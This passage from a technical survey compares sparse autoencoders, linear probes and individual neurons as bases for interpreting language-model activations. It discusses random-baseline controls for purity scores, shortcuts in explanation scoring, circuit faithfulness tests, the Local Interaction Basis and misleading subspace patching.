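Most of the SAEs' disadvantage in detection disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the element. The low score of 0.695 therefore seems to reflect inaccurate descriptions more than bad directions. Detection was also rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914.

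The logistic probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than SAE elements, whereas the difference of means did well at both detection and steering. The probe may steer worse because its weights partly serve to cancel other concepts, as in the formality example, so adding its direction to the activations would change those concepts too. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that better labels also improve steering. They matched SAE elements in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these elements scored below prompting but about as high as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This shows that some SAE elements steer well. But the scores aren't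 directly comparable, because they kept only concepts with a good element, while AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Prompting also did better with their simpler labels.

Other recent comparisons mostly favour supervised directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, in which the difference of means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE elements. The two methods used different layers, so the basis may not explain the whole gap. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies a model of protein structure. It reports an F1 of 0.82 for a probe that detects strands, a common structure in proteins, and 0.51 for the best single SAE element. A probe trained on all the SAE elements together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance on such structures in the same part of the network, so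 the SAE had kept the information but spread it over several elements.

### Why better detection doesn't mean a purer basis

These comparisons give probes an advantage that has little to do with bases. Each probe is trained on the same label used to evaluate it, while an SAE's directions are learned without information about which concepts will be tested. Even when labelled data is used to choose an SAE element, the choice is limited to directions that already exist. A collection of 500 probes also isn't an alternative description of the layer, because the probes don't have to reconstruct the activations or cover concepts outside the list.

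An SAE element might also score lower than a probe because its concept is narrower than the label. The "living room" element did badly on French text, but it may be a very pure detector of the English phrase. Detection scores such as AUROC depend on coverage as well as purity, but not on how rare the concept is. Suppose an element activates on 60% of the texts with a concept and on no others, while a probe activates on 90% of them and on 10% of all other texts. If both are treated as on-off detectors, the probe has the higher AUROC, 0.9 against 0.8. But if only 1% of texts contain the concept, it is present in all the texts that activate the element and in only 8% of those that activate the probe.

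There is little sign that this explains the AxBench results, where SAE elements still scored poorly on F1 when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. But F1 also penalises missed examples, so it can't show which units were purer.

It is also unclear how much a perfect basis would help. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, since logistic regression can already find any direction given enough labels. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. SAEs performed poorly in probing there too, and none of those tested recovered the directions perfectly. Because the directions are known, researchers can check each SAE element against them, which they can't do when a probe outperforms an SAE on a real model.

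## Whether purity scores can tell a learned basis from a random one

A high purity score supports a basis only if bases known to be arbitrary score lower. Researchers who use sparse dictionaries often cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. Earlier tests of random directions gave mixed results. In BERT, annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, but random directions scored lower than neurons in *Network Dissection* and lower than SAE elements in the 2023 comparison of explanation scores.

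In those tests, the random directions were mostly plain projections, without the learned thresholds or thousands of extra elements that an SAE has. Newer studies use stricter controls that randomize either part of the SAE or the whole network.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 elements, with about 20 active at a time, so its size and sparsity matched the data. They compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with two newer designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each input, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

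When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some element had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

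An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. The test is hard because 20 features are active at a time, which is a lot for 100 dimensions. If each has a strength of about 1, the projection onto an absent feature's direction is typically about 0.45. But TopK's result was nearly perfect when the features were equally common, so the number of active features alone doesn't explain why the other designs failed.

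### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the right features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. They used the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each element's decoder direction stays at its random starting value. Training still adjusts the encoder, which determines when the element activates.
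- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so each element responds to a random projection. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini used an element's description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages activated the element, so guessing would give 0.5. Sparse probing used the single element that best separated a labelled concept. Causal editing tested whether swapping some of an SAE's activations could change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

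Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results) and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active elements on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the better of two ways of drawing the random directions.

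| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one element | Probing, five elements | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder's directions were also not entirely random, because they were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Across both models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-element probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per variant, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence of equality. Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs is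 therefore too strong, but the gaps are still surprisingly small.

In Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK's one-element probing score was 0.766 when fully trained and 0.752 with a soft-frozen decoder. Its editing scores, 0.533 and 0.519, are hard to interpret. One frozen-decoder baseline for Llama explained no variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, probably because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5.

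Whether these results undermine purity scores depends on which part of the SAE is random. Purity and explanation scores measure when a unit activates, which depends on the encoder. Two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their units are learned detectors attached to random or partly random directions. It isn't very surprising that these units respond to recognisable concepts.

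The frozen encoder is the better test of purity because its detectors are random. Only about 30% of its BatchTopK elements had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Explanation scores therefore distinguished learned activation patterns from random ones, but they couldn't show whether the decoder's directions were right, which matters for steering.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

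A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues consider this a very limited adjustment, and calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has essentially no chance of reaching the exact direction of an arbitrary feature.

A partial match is much easier to reach. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so turning one by 37 degrees towards the other raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.6. With the same turn, whichever of the dictionary's 73,728 elements starts closest to a given feature could reach about 0.67. Leask and colleagues counted 0.7 as a close match between dictionaries, so it's more accurate to call the soft-frozen decoder partly learned than random.

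Tightening the limit gives some support to Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the one-element probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The probing and editing scores seem to depend only weakly on how much of each direction the SAE has learned.

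### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally, but on randomized networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They then scored 100 elements from each SAE by "fuzzing", in which a language model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the element's description.

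In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues found few interpretable features after shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer.

The high scores probably come from the text itself. A random transformer still starts from a fixed vector for each token, so "dog" produces related activations wherever it appears. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so we can use an SAE to look for the new directions much as we would have for the old ones.

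Nonlinear layers complicate this argument, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs preserved sparse structure and might have added some. They did not determine which effect matters more in a full transformer.

Another control supports this explanation. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector but kept the rest of the network's trained weights, scores fell to near chance, and the SAE could no longer find anything consistent about "dog".

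The high scores in random networks may be accurate, since an element that activates only on "dog" is pure whether or not the network has learned anything about dogs. Elements from the randomized networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The trained networks contained more abstract concepts, but the average explanation score didn't reflect this.

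This experiment tests something different from the frozen SAEs, because the SAE learned its directions from the activations in both the trained and the random network. Similar scores show that a pure unit can reflect the data instead of anything the network learned, but they don't show that an arbitrary basis would do as well. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline.

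### Mixed concepts in the most active elements

Average scores can also hide polysemanticity within a trained dictionary. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that SAE elements should work together as a set of "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. The set should also cover all relevant concepts and contain no dead elements, and only a few elements should be active for any one input.

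An ordinary average counts every element equally, although some are used far more than others. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang tested, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of elements supplied 7.8% of the total activation. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked elements by "dominance", each element's average share of the total activation, and scored each quarter of the ranking separately.

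Their score also depends on predicting how strongly an element activates, not just whether it does. A language model reads the element's description and sees three inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the element's activation range. It then ranks them by how strongly it expects each to activate the element. Random guessing would give the right order 17% of the time.

Yes-or-no tests can miss a second concept when an element rarely activates. Suppose an element responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on 1 token in 10,000. A random sample of test passages may mention neither, and a description that lists only Socrates would then correctly predict no activation on every passage. Including passages that activate the element makes the test less likely to miss the second concept.

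Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of elements and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but was not significant for JumpReLU. A lower score could mean that a concept is hard to describe rather than that the element is polysemantic. But Zhang and Wang also found that dominant elements were less pure in 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they could check each element against known concepts without a language model. Polysemanticity is therefore a plausible explanation, though the average effect is small.

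Dominant elements were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one SAE, an element activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely activated together, and both would probably look pure, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. Zhang and Wang call this "feature sharding", and a score computed for one element at a time can't detect it.

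### Scores that don't require the explanation

An explanation score can be high for reasons unrelated to the unit or its description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts explanations of SAE elements. Passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens if they didn't activate the element and 1.9 if they did. A rule that only counted marked tokens, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

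Simulation scores, which compare predicted and actual activations, have a similar problem. Over 91% of Neuronpedia's stored activating examples place the strongest activation on the middle token. Without using any information about the concept, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73.

The existence of these shortcuts doesn't show that language models used them. Removing the clues in the marks did not change the accuracy of the only scorer Chen tested this on. On ordinary passages cut at random points, another scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when given the real explanations and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. Explanations can therefore carry information about a unit, but the absolute score is a poor guide to how much information they carry.

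Purity scores also depend on the test data. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random sample of examples, the wording of the explanations and the model that wrote them. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For a purity score based on how well activation strength separated examples of a concept from other text, the random sample alone accounted for over 60% of the variance. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best elements often differed between samples. A difference between averages over many units is therefore more believable than a claim about which units are purest.

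### Defences and stricter tests

Synthetic data provides one defence of the existing scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and checked whether common scores ranked them correctly. Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the labels combined features the SAE was expected to learn with ones it wasn't, the rank correlation between the probing score and the SAE's true accuracy was 0.55 for probes that used one element and 0.82 for those that used 16. This is good evidence that probing scores partly reflect whether an SAE has found the right directions.

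Probing was less useful for distinguishing good SAEs from one another. With 16 elements and simple labels, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also repeated the tests on a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B and estimated that one-element probing scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between trained SAEs and frozen decoders would be too small to detect by comparing single runs.

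*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) proposes another response, which is to remove the written explanation from the evaluation. This prevents a bad description from making a good unit look impure, but a random control is still needed.

Checking whether an SAE's elements reappear across training runs is a stricter test of its directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one. In the normal network, about half of the elements reappeared in at least 95% of runs with different seeds. In the random network, very few did, though its elements could still get high explanation scores.

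This result also suggests that ordinary SAEs learn more than the soft-frozen decoder can. If a direction starts perpendicular to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their similarity reaches 0.6. If two runs each did this for the same feature, the resulting elements would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Gerasimov and colleagues required a similarity of 0.7 to count an element as reappearing, so the elements that reappeared had almost certainly turned more than 37 degrees from their random starting points.

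Testing whether different training runs learn the same directions requires its own random control. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction error seemed to have levelled off, although their directions matched between runs hardly better than those of random dictionaries. A reproducible direction can also be impure, so this test complements purity scores but can't replace them.

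### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same score and the same inputs for every basis. If the score relies on explanations, the models and instructions must also be the same. The thresholds need to be comparable too, because the choice of threshold can affect a unit's purity more than the choice of direction does.

Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs. A unit's values follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 when the concept is present and on 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold makes the unit look much purer, but it misses more of the concept:

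| Threshold | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 84% |
| 3 | 54% | 16% |
| 4 | 88% | 2% |

One solution is to set thresholds so that units in every basis are active equally often, and to report coverage alongside purity. Using the same threshold rule for every basis doesn't always make units equally active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the explanation score in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. The score counts a 21-token passage as active if the unit's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum. A plain projection is positive for about half of all tokens, so almost every passage would count as active, and a description that always predicted activation would get a nearly perfect score.

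The learned and random bases should also have the same number of units active on each input and the same total number of units. The best of 70,000 units is likely to fit a concept better than the best of 2,000, even if all of them are random. Frozen SAEs are useful controls partly because they can have the same size and sparsity as the trained SAE.

The random control must suit the claim. A frozen encoder tests whether a basis has purer activation patterns than chance, while a frozen decoder tests whether a score depends on learned output directions. A random network tests whether the concepts come from training, and shuffled explanations test whether the scorer uses the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training several controls on the same data, repeating each with different seeds, and comparing the learned basis with them on each metric separately.

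The rotation test in *Network Dissection* meets these requirements unusually well because it changed only the axes. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of neurons with random mixtures is informative for the same reason. For SAEs, the best comparison is between trained and frozen encoders, and it favours the trained ones. The 2023 explanation scores are weaker evidence because the thresholds for the other bases were cruder. A high score for one basis alone, such as the share of ICA components that annotators could label, can't show that the basis is better than a random one.

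## Which coordinates the network computes with: causal tests

Purity scores measure how well people can interpret a layer's coordinates, but the network's later layers may combine the activations along different directions. Some researchers think the right basis is the one people can understand, while others think it's the one in which the computation is simplest, with few coordinates involved in any task and few connections between them. These bases can differ. For example, if later layers use only the sum of the values for French and law, the simplest description has one coordinate for the sum, although two separate coordinates would be purer.

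Researchers test which coordinates the network uses by altering activations and measuring how the output changes.

### Circuits, mean ablation, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a set of units, sometimes with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a particular task. The usual test is mean ablation, which fixes every unit outside the circuit at its average value over a dataset, so that those units carry no information about the current input.

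Let m measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, such as "are" to "is" after "The parents". If m(M) is the value for the full model, m(C) the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the value with every unit ablated, then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.2 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

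Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the units that help the model do the task, while others want to find every unit that affects the result, including those that hurt performance. Leaving out the harmful units can push faithfulness above 1, which is good for the first purpose and bad for the second. The score also depends on the circuit's size, so a fair comparison covers many sizes.

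Mean-ablating every coordinate of a layer gives the same vector in any rotated basis, because rotating the average gives the average of the rotated vectors. The basis matters only when some coordinates are left unablated. Circuit size therefore measures how compactly a basis captures the relevant information, as does the number of coordinates a sparse probe needs.

### The early advantage of sparse dictionaries

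In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE elements in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, each with 64 times as many elements as its input has dimensions. The tasks involved subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron or SAE element affected the answer, and kept those with the largest effects.

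Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Ablating a few SAE nodes destroyed performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The SAE circuits had an unfair advantage because they included nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector instead of a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these error nodes can't fairly be compared with neurons. Removing them from the residual stream severely reduced the performance the circuits could reach.

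Human raters also found SAE elements more interpretable than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, random SAE elements averaged 53 and random neurons averaged 33. For those most influential in an agreement task, the averages were 62 for SAE elements and 30 for neurons.

Another test used a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier relied partly on gender and was 62% accurate on balanced data. Switching off SAE elements that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised accuracy to 88.5%. Switching off neurons raised it to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons.

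But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. Their circuits used the coordinates of MLP outputs, which the block computes by multiplying its neurons' activations by another weight matrix. They therefore compared SAEs with coordinates that there is little theoretical reason to expect to be special.

### MLP activations in larger models

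Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with MLP activations, taken before that multiplication. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same four types of agreement task. For each task, they found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many elements as dimensions.

Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar levels of faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the elementwise nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis.

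The number of units may also matter. An MLP block's output is h₁w₁ + … + hₙwₙ, where hᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is its output direction. Each block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so its neurons already form a dictionary with 3.5 times as many directions as dimensions, and the network itself computes the coefficient of each direction. Testing randomly rotated MLP activations would separate the effect of the choice of axes from the effect of having more of them.

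Circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits at first, but this gap depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. They first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the gradient along the way. They then tried RelP, which freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its value for the current input. For instance, SiLU multiplies x by σ(x), and RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. With RelP, they could trace each neuron's contribution in a single backward pass.

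With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. RelP only ranked the neurons, and the final tests used the original model. The SAEs trained on MLP outputs improved only slightly with RelP, so inaccurate rankings had apparently made neurons look worse than they were.

The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and wider SAEs made little difference to circuit size. This is good evidence that a task can be described as compactly with neurons as with publicly available SAEs. But agreement is a simple task. Also, none of the SAEs was trained on the MLP activations themselves, and a dictionary trained on those activations might give smaller circuits.

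A circuit with few units can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections, the best method had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. For this task, the neuron basis gives a small set of neurons but not yet a simple account of how they work together.

### Small circuits with impure neurons

Finding a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons encodes a single concept. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas. The test sentences about secretaries and cars contain no chemistry, so during the test the neuron responds only to plural subjects. Ablating it would have just as large an effect even if chemical formulas caused 90% of its activations on ordinary text.

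Some neurons in the agreement circuits seem to respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron's automated descriptions mention chemical production for positive activations and French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va" for negative ones. Another's mention "There" and "Here" for one sign and the letter G at train stations for the other. The descriptions may be wrong, but they give little reason to think these neurons are monosemantic.

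Arora and colleagues also found neurons whose role in a task was much clearer than their descriptions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron's contribution to the output separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

One neuron had an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, although its description was about the word "and" before lists. Another had an AUROC of 0.990 for sums ending in 7, and its description included years ending in 7 in discussions of US presidents. The second neuron could be purer than its description suggests, because "numbers ending in 7" might cover both uses. The first neuron is harder to explain this way. The agreement and addition experiments mostly test a unit's purity within a task, which is a separate question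 from its purity on ordinary text.

### The state-capitals circuit

Arora and colleagues next looked for neurons that carry out intermediate steps of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first identify Texas and then recall Austin. They excluded by hand 12 neurons that were always active and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Among the rest, their method found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five predictions.

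They then picked 23 of the 257 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. The groups matched those that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 by using a learned dictionary on another model.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels, but scaling the "state" group didn't change it. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

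These effects are causal, and a label that predicts an effect is more convincing than one that only fits the top examples. But the diagram depends on selecting 9% of the neurons based on their descriptions, and the other 234 also contributed to the answer. Even some of the selected neurons fit their group's label poorly. One in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also chose a separate factor for each group. Applying the same range of factors to random groups of the remaining neurons would be a useful control.

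Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest finding better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. If this works, groups of neurons may be the natural unit for people to interpret, even though the network computes each neuron separately.

### Structure that comes from the data

PCA, ICA and ordinary SAEs use only a layer's activations, so they may find patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. For example, if long sentences in a dataset tend to contain rare words, the activations may reflect that correlation even if no later layer depends on it. In an extreme case, SAEs found pure elements in Heap and colleagues' randomized transformers, which had learned nothing.

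A network's computation can also leave structure in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer receives a number x and has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer uses only their sum, which is |x|. If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the variance is 0.5 along (1, −1)/√2 and 0.18 along (1, 1)/√2. PCA therefore ranks (1, −1)/√2 first, although this direction carries x with its sign, which the network never uses again. A sparse dictionary would favour the two neuron axes, because only one neuron is positive at a time. The next layer uses only the coordinate along (1, 1)/√2, but the activations alone don't show this.

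*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found a similar problem in small models trained on formal languages. It identified meaningful SAE elements, but altering them did not have the intended effects. Changing the SAE's training objective to exploit the structure of the data produced elements with more predictable effects.

One reply is that training adapts a network to its data, so the structure in the data should overlap with the structure the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducible SAE elements matter more for prediction than other elements, which supports this. The result suggests that SAEs find much of what the network uses, but it doesn't show that any individual SAE direction exactly matches one the network uses.

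Researchers can also choose directions from the activations first and then test their effects, as Marks and colleagues did. This removes directions with no effect on a task. But it can't combine ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) into a single coordinate for |x|, because both neurons would pass the test.

Another reply is that people can't learn what a computation is about from the weights alone. Someone might work out exactly how a network separates class A from class B without knowing what the classes are. Relating the network's coordinates to human concepts requires inputs, and therefore activations. This is a good argument against ignoring activations, but it doesn't show that activations alone are enough.

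### The Local Interaction Basis

A natural response is to choose axes using both the activations and their effects on the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, do this in two stages, working backwards from the network's output:

1. Run PCA on the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute the gradient of every coordinate in the next layer with respect to the current layer's activations, for every input. Find the perpendicular directions that best summarise these gradients, drop those with almost no effect, and scale the rest by the size of their effect.

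In the earlier two-neuron layer, French and law are equally common and PCA can't identify which axes to use. If one output of the next layer is three times the strength of French and another equals the strength of law, a small step along the French direction has three times the effect of the same step along the law direction, so gradients can identify the two concepts' directions. If both outputs had the same weight, every direction would have the same overall effect, and gradients couldn't identify the concepts' directions either.

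Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such models tend to represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a direction counts as pure if a single wave explains most of its variance. The table shows how many of 30 directions (the top ten in each of three layers) were at least 90% pure.

| Basis | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run | Fifth run |
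|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

The new basis has a higher total than PCA, 74 against 68, but only because of the last run. In the other four runs, PCA has 63 and the new basis has 61. Using gradients therefore gave no consistent advantage in purity.

The new basis did help to exclude directions that the network doesn't use. In the middle layer, PCA had about 14 irrelevant directions across the five runs, and the new basis had 3. The new basis also needed fewer connections across the attention layer in every run, but across the MLP layer in only three of the five.

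The results were better for small image classifiers. In each layer, the method found one direction that accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The true category explained only 54% of the variance along one such direction, so values along it also varied considerably within each category. But replacing each image's value with the average for its true category raised the model's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

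In GPT-2 Small, the new basis gave slightly sparser connections than PCA in some layers, but its directions were no easier to interpret. It also can't have more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so it can't separate concepts in superposition. This limit might explain the poor results for language models, but choosing directions for their effects doesn't always make them purer, even in the much simpler addition network.

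### When patching activates an unused pathway

Researchers can also search for coordinates that, when changed, alter the output in a specified way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. It then learns a direction for which copying the activations' projection from one input to another makes the network behave as if the variable had changed. This copying is called subspace patching.

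Mueller and colleagues report that DAS did best in the part of *MIB* that tests how well methods locate such variables, while SAE elements did no better than the original coordinates. DAS has an advantage here because, as with a linear probe, the researcher specifies in advance which variable to look for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with nonlinear components in a later competition on the same benchmark. But flexible nonlinear maps need careful controls, because without limits they can match an algorithm even to a random network.

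Patching along a linear direction can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, a network might have three neurons with activations (x, 0, x) and an output of 2h₂ + h₃. This network copies x to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

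Patching from an input with x = 5 into one with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred x, but the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch switched on the second neuron using information about x from the first. Patching either of these neurons alone would not have changed the output.

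Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer in this example is Mary. They used DAS to find directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP layer's activations and one in the residual stream. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later weights could use directly. In the table, a 100% fall in the model's preference for the right name means that, on average, it no longer prefers either name.

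| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Usable part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the layer's MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Usable part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual direction passed both tests. After replacing the layer's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction with a larger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the layer had learned.

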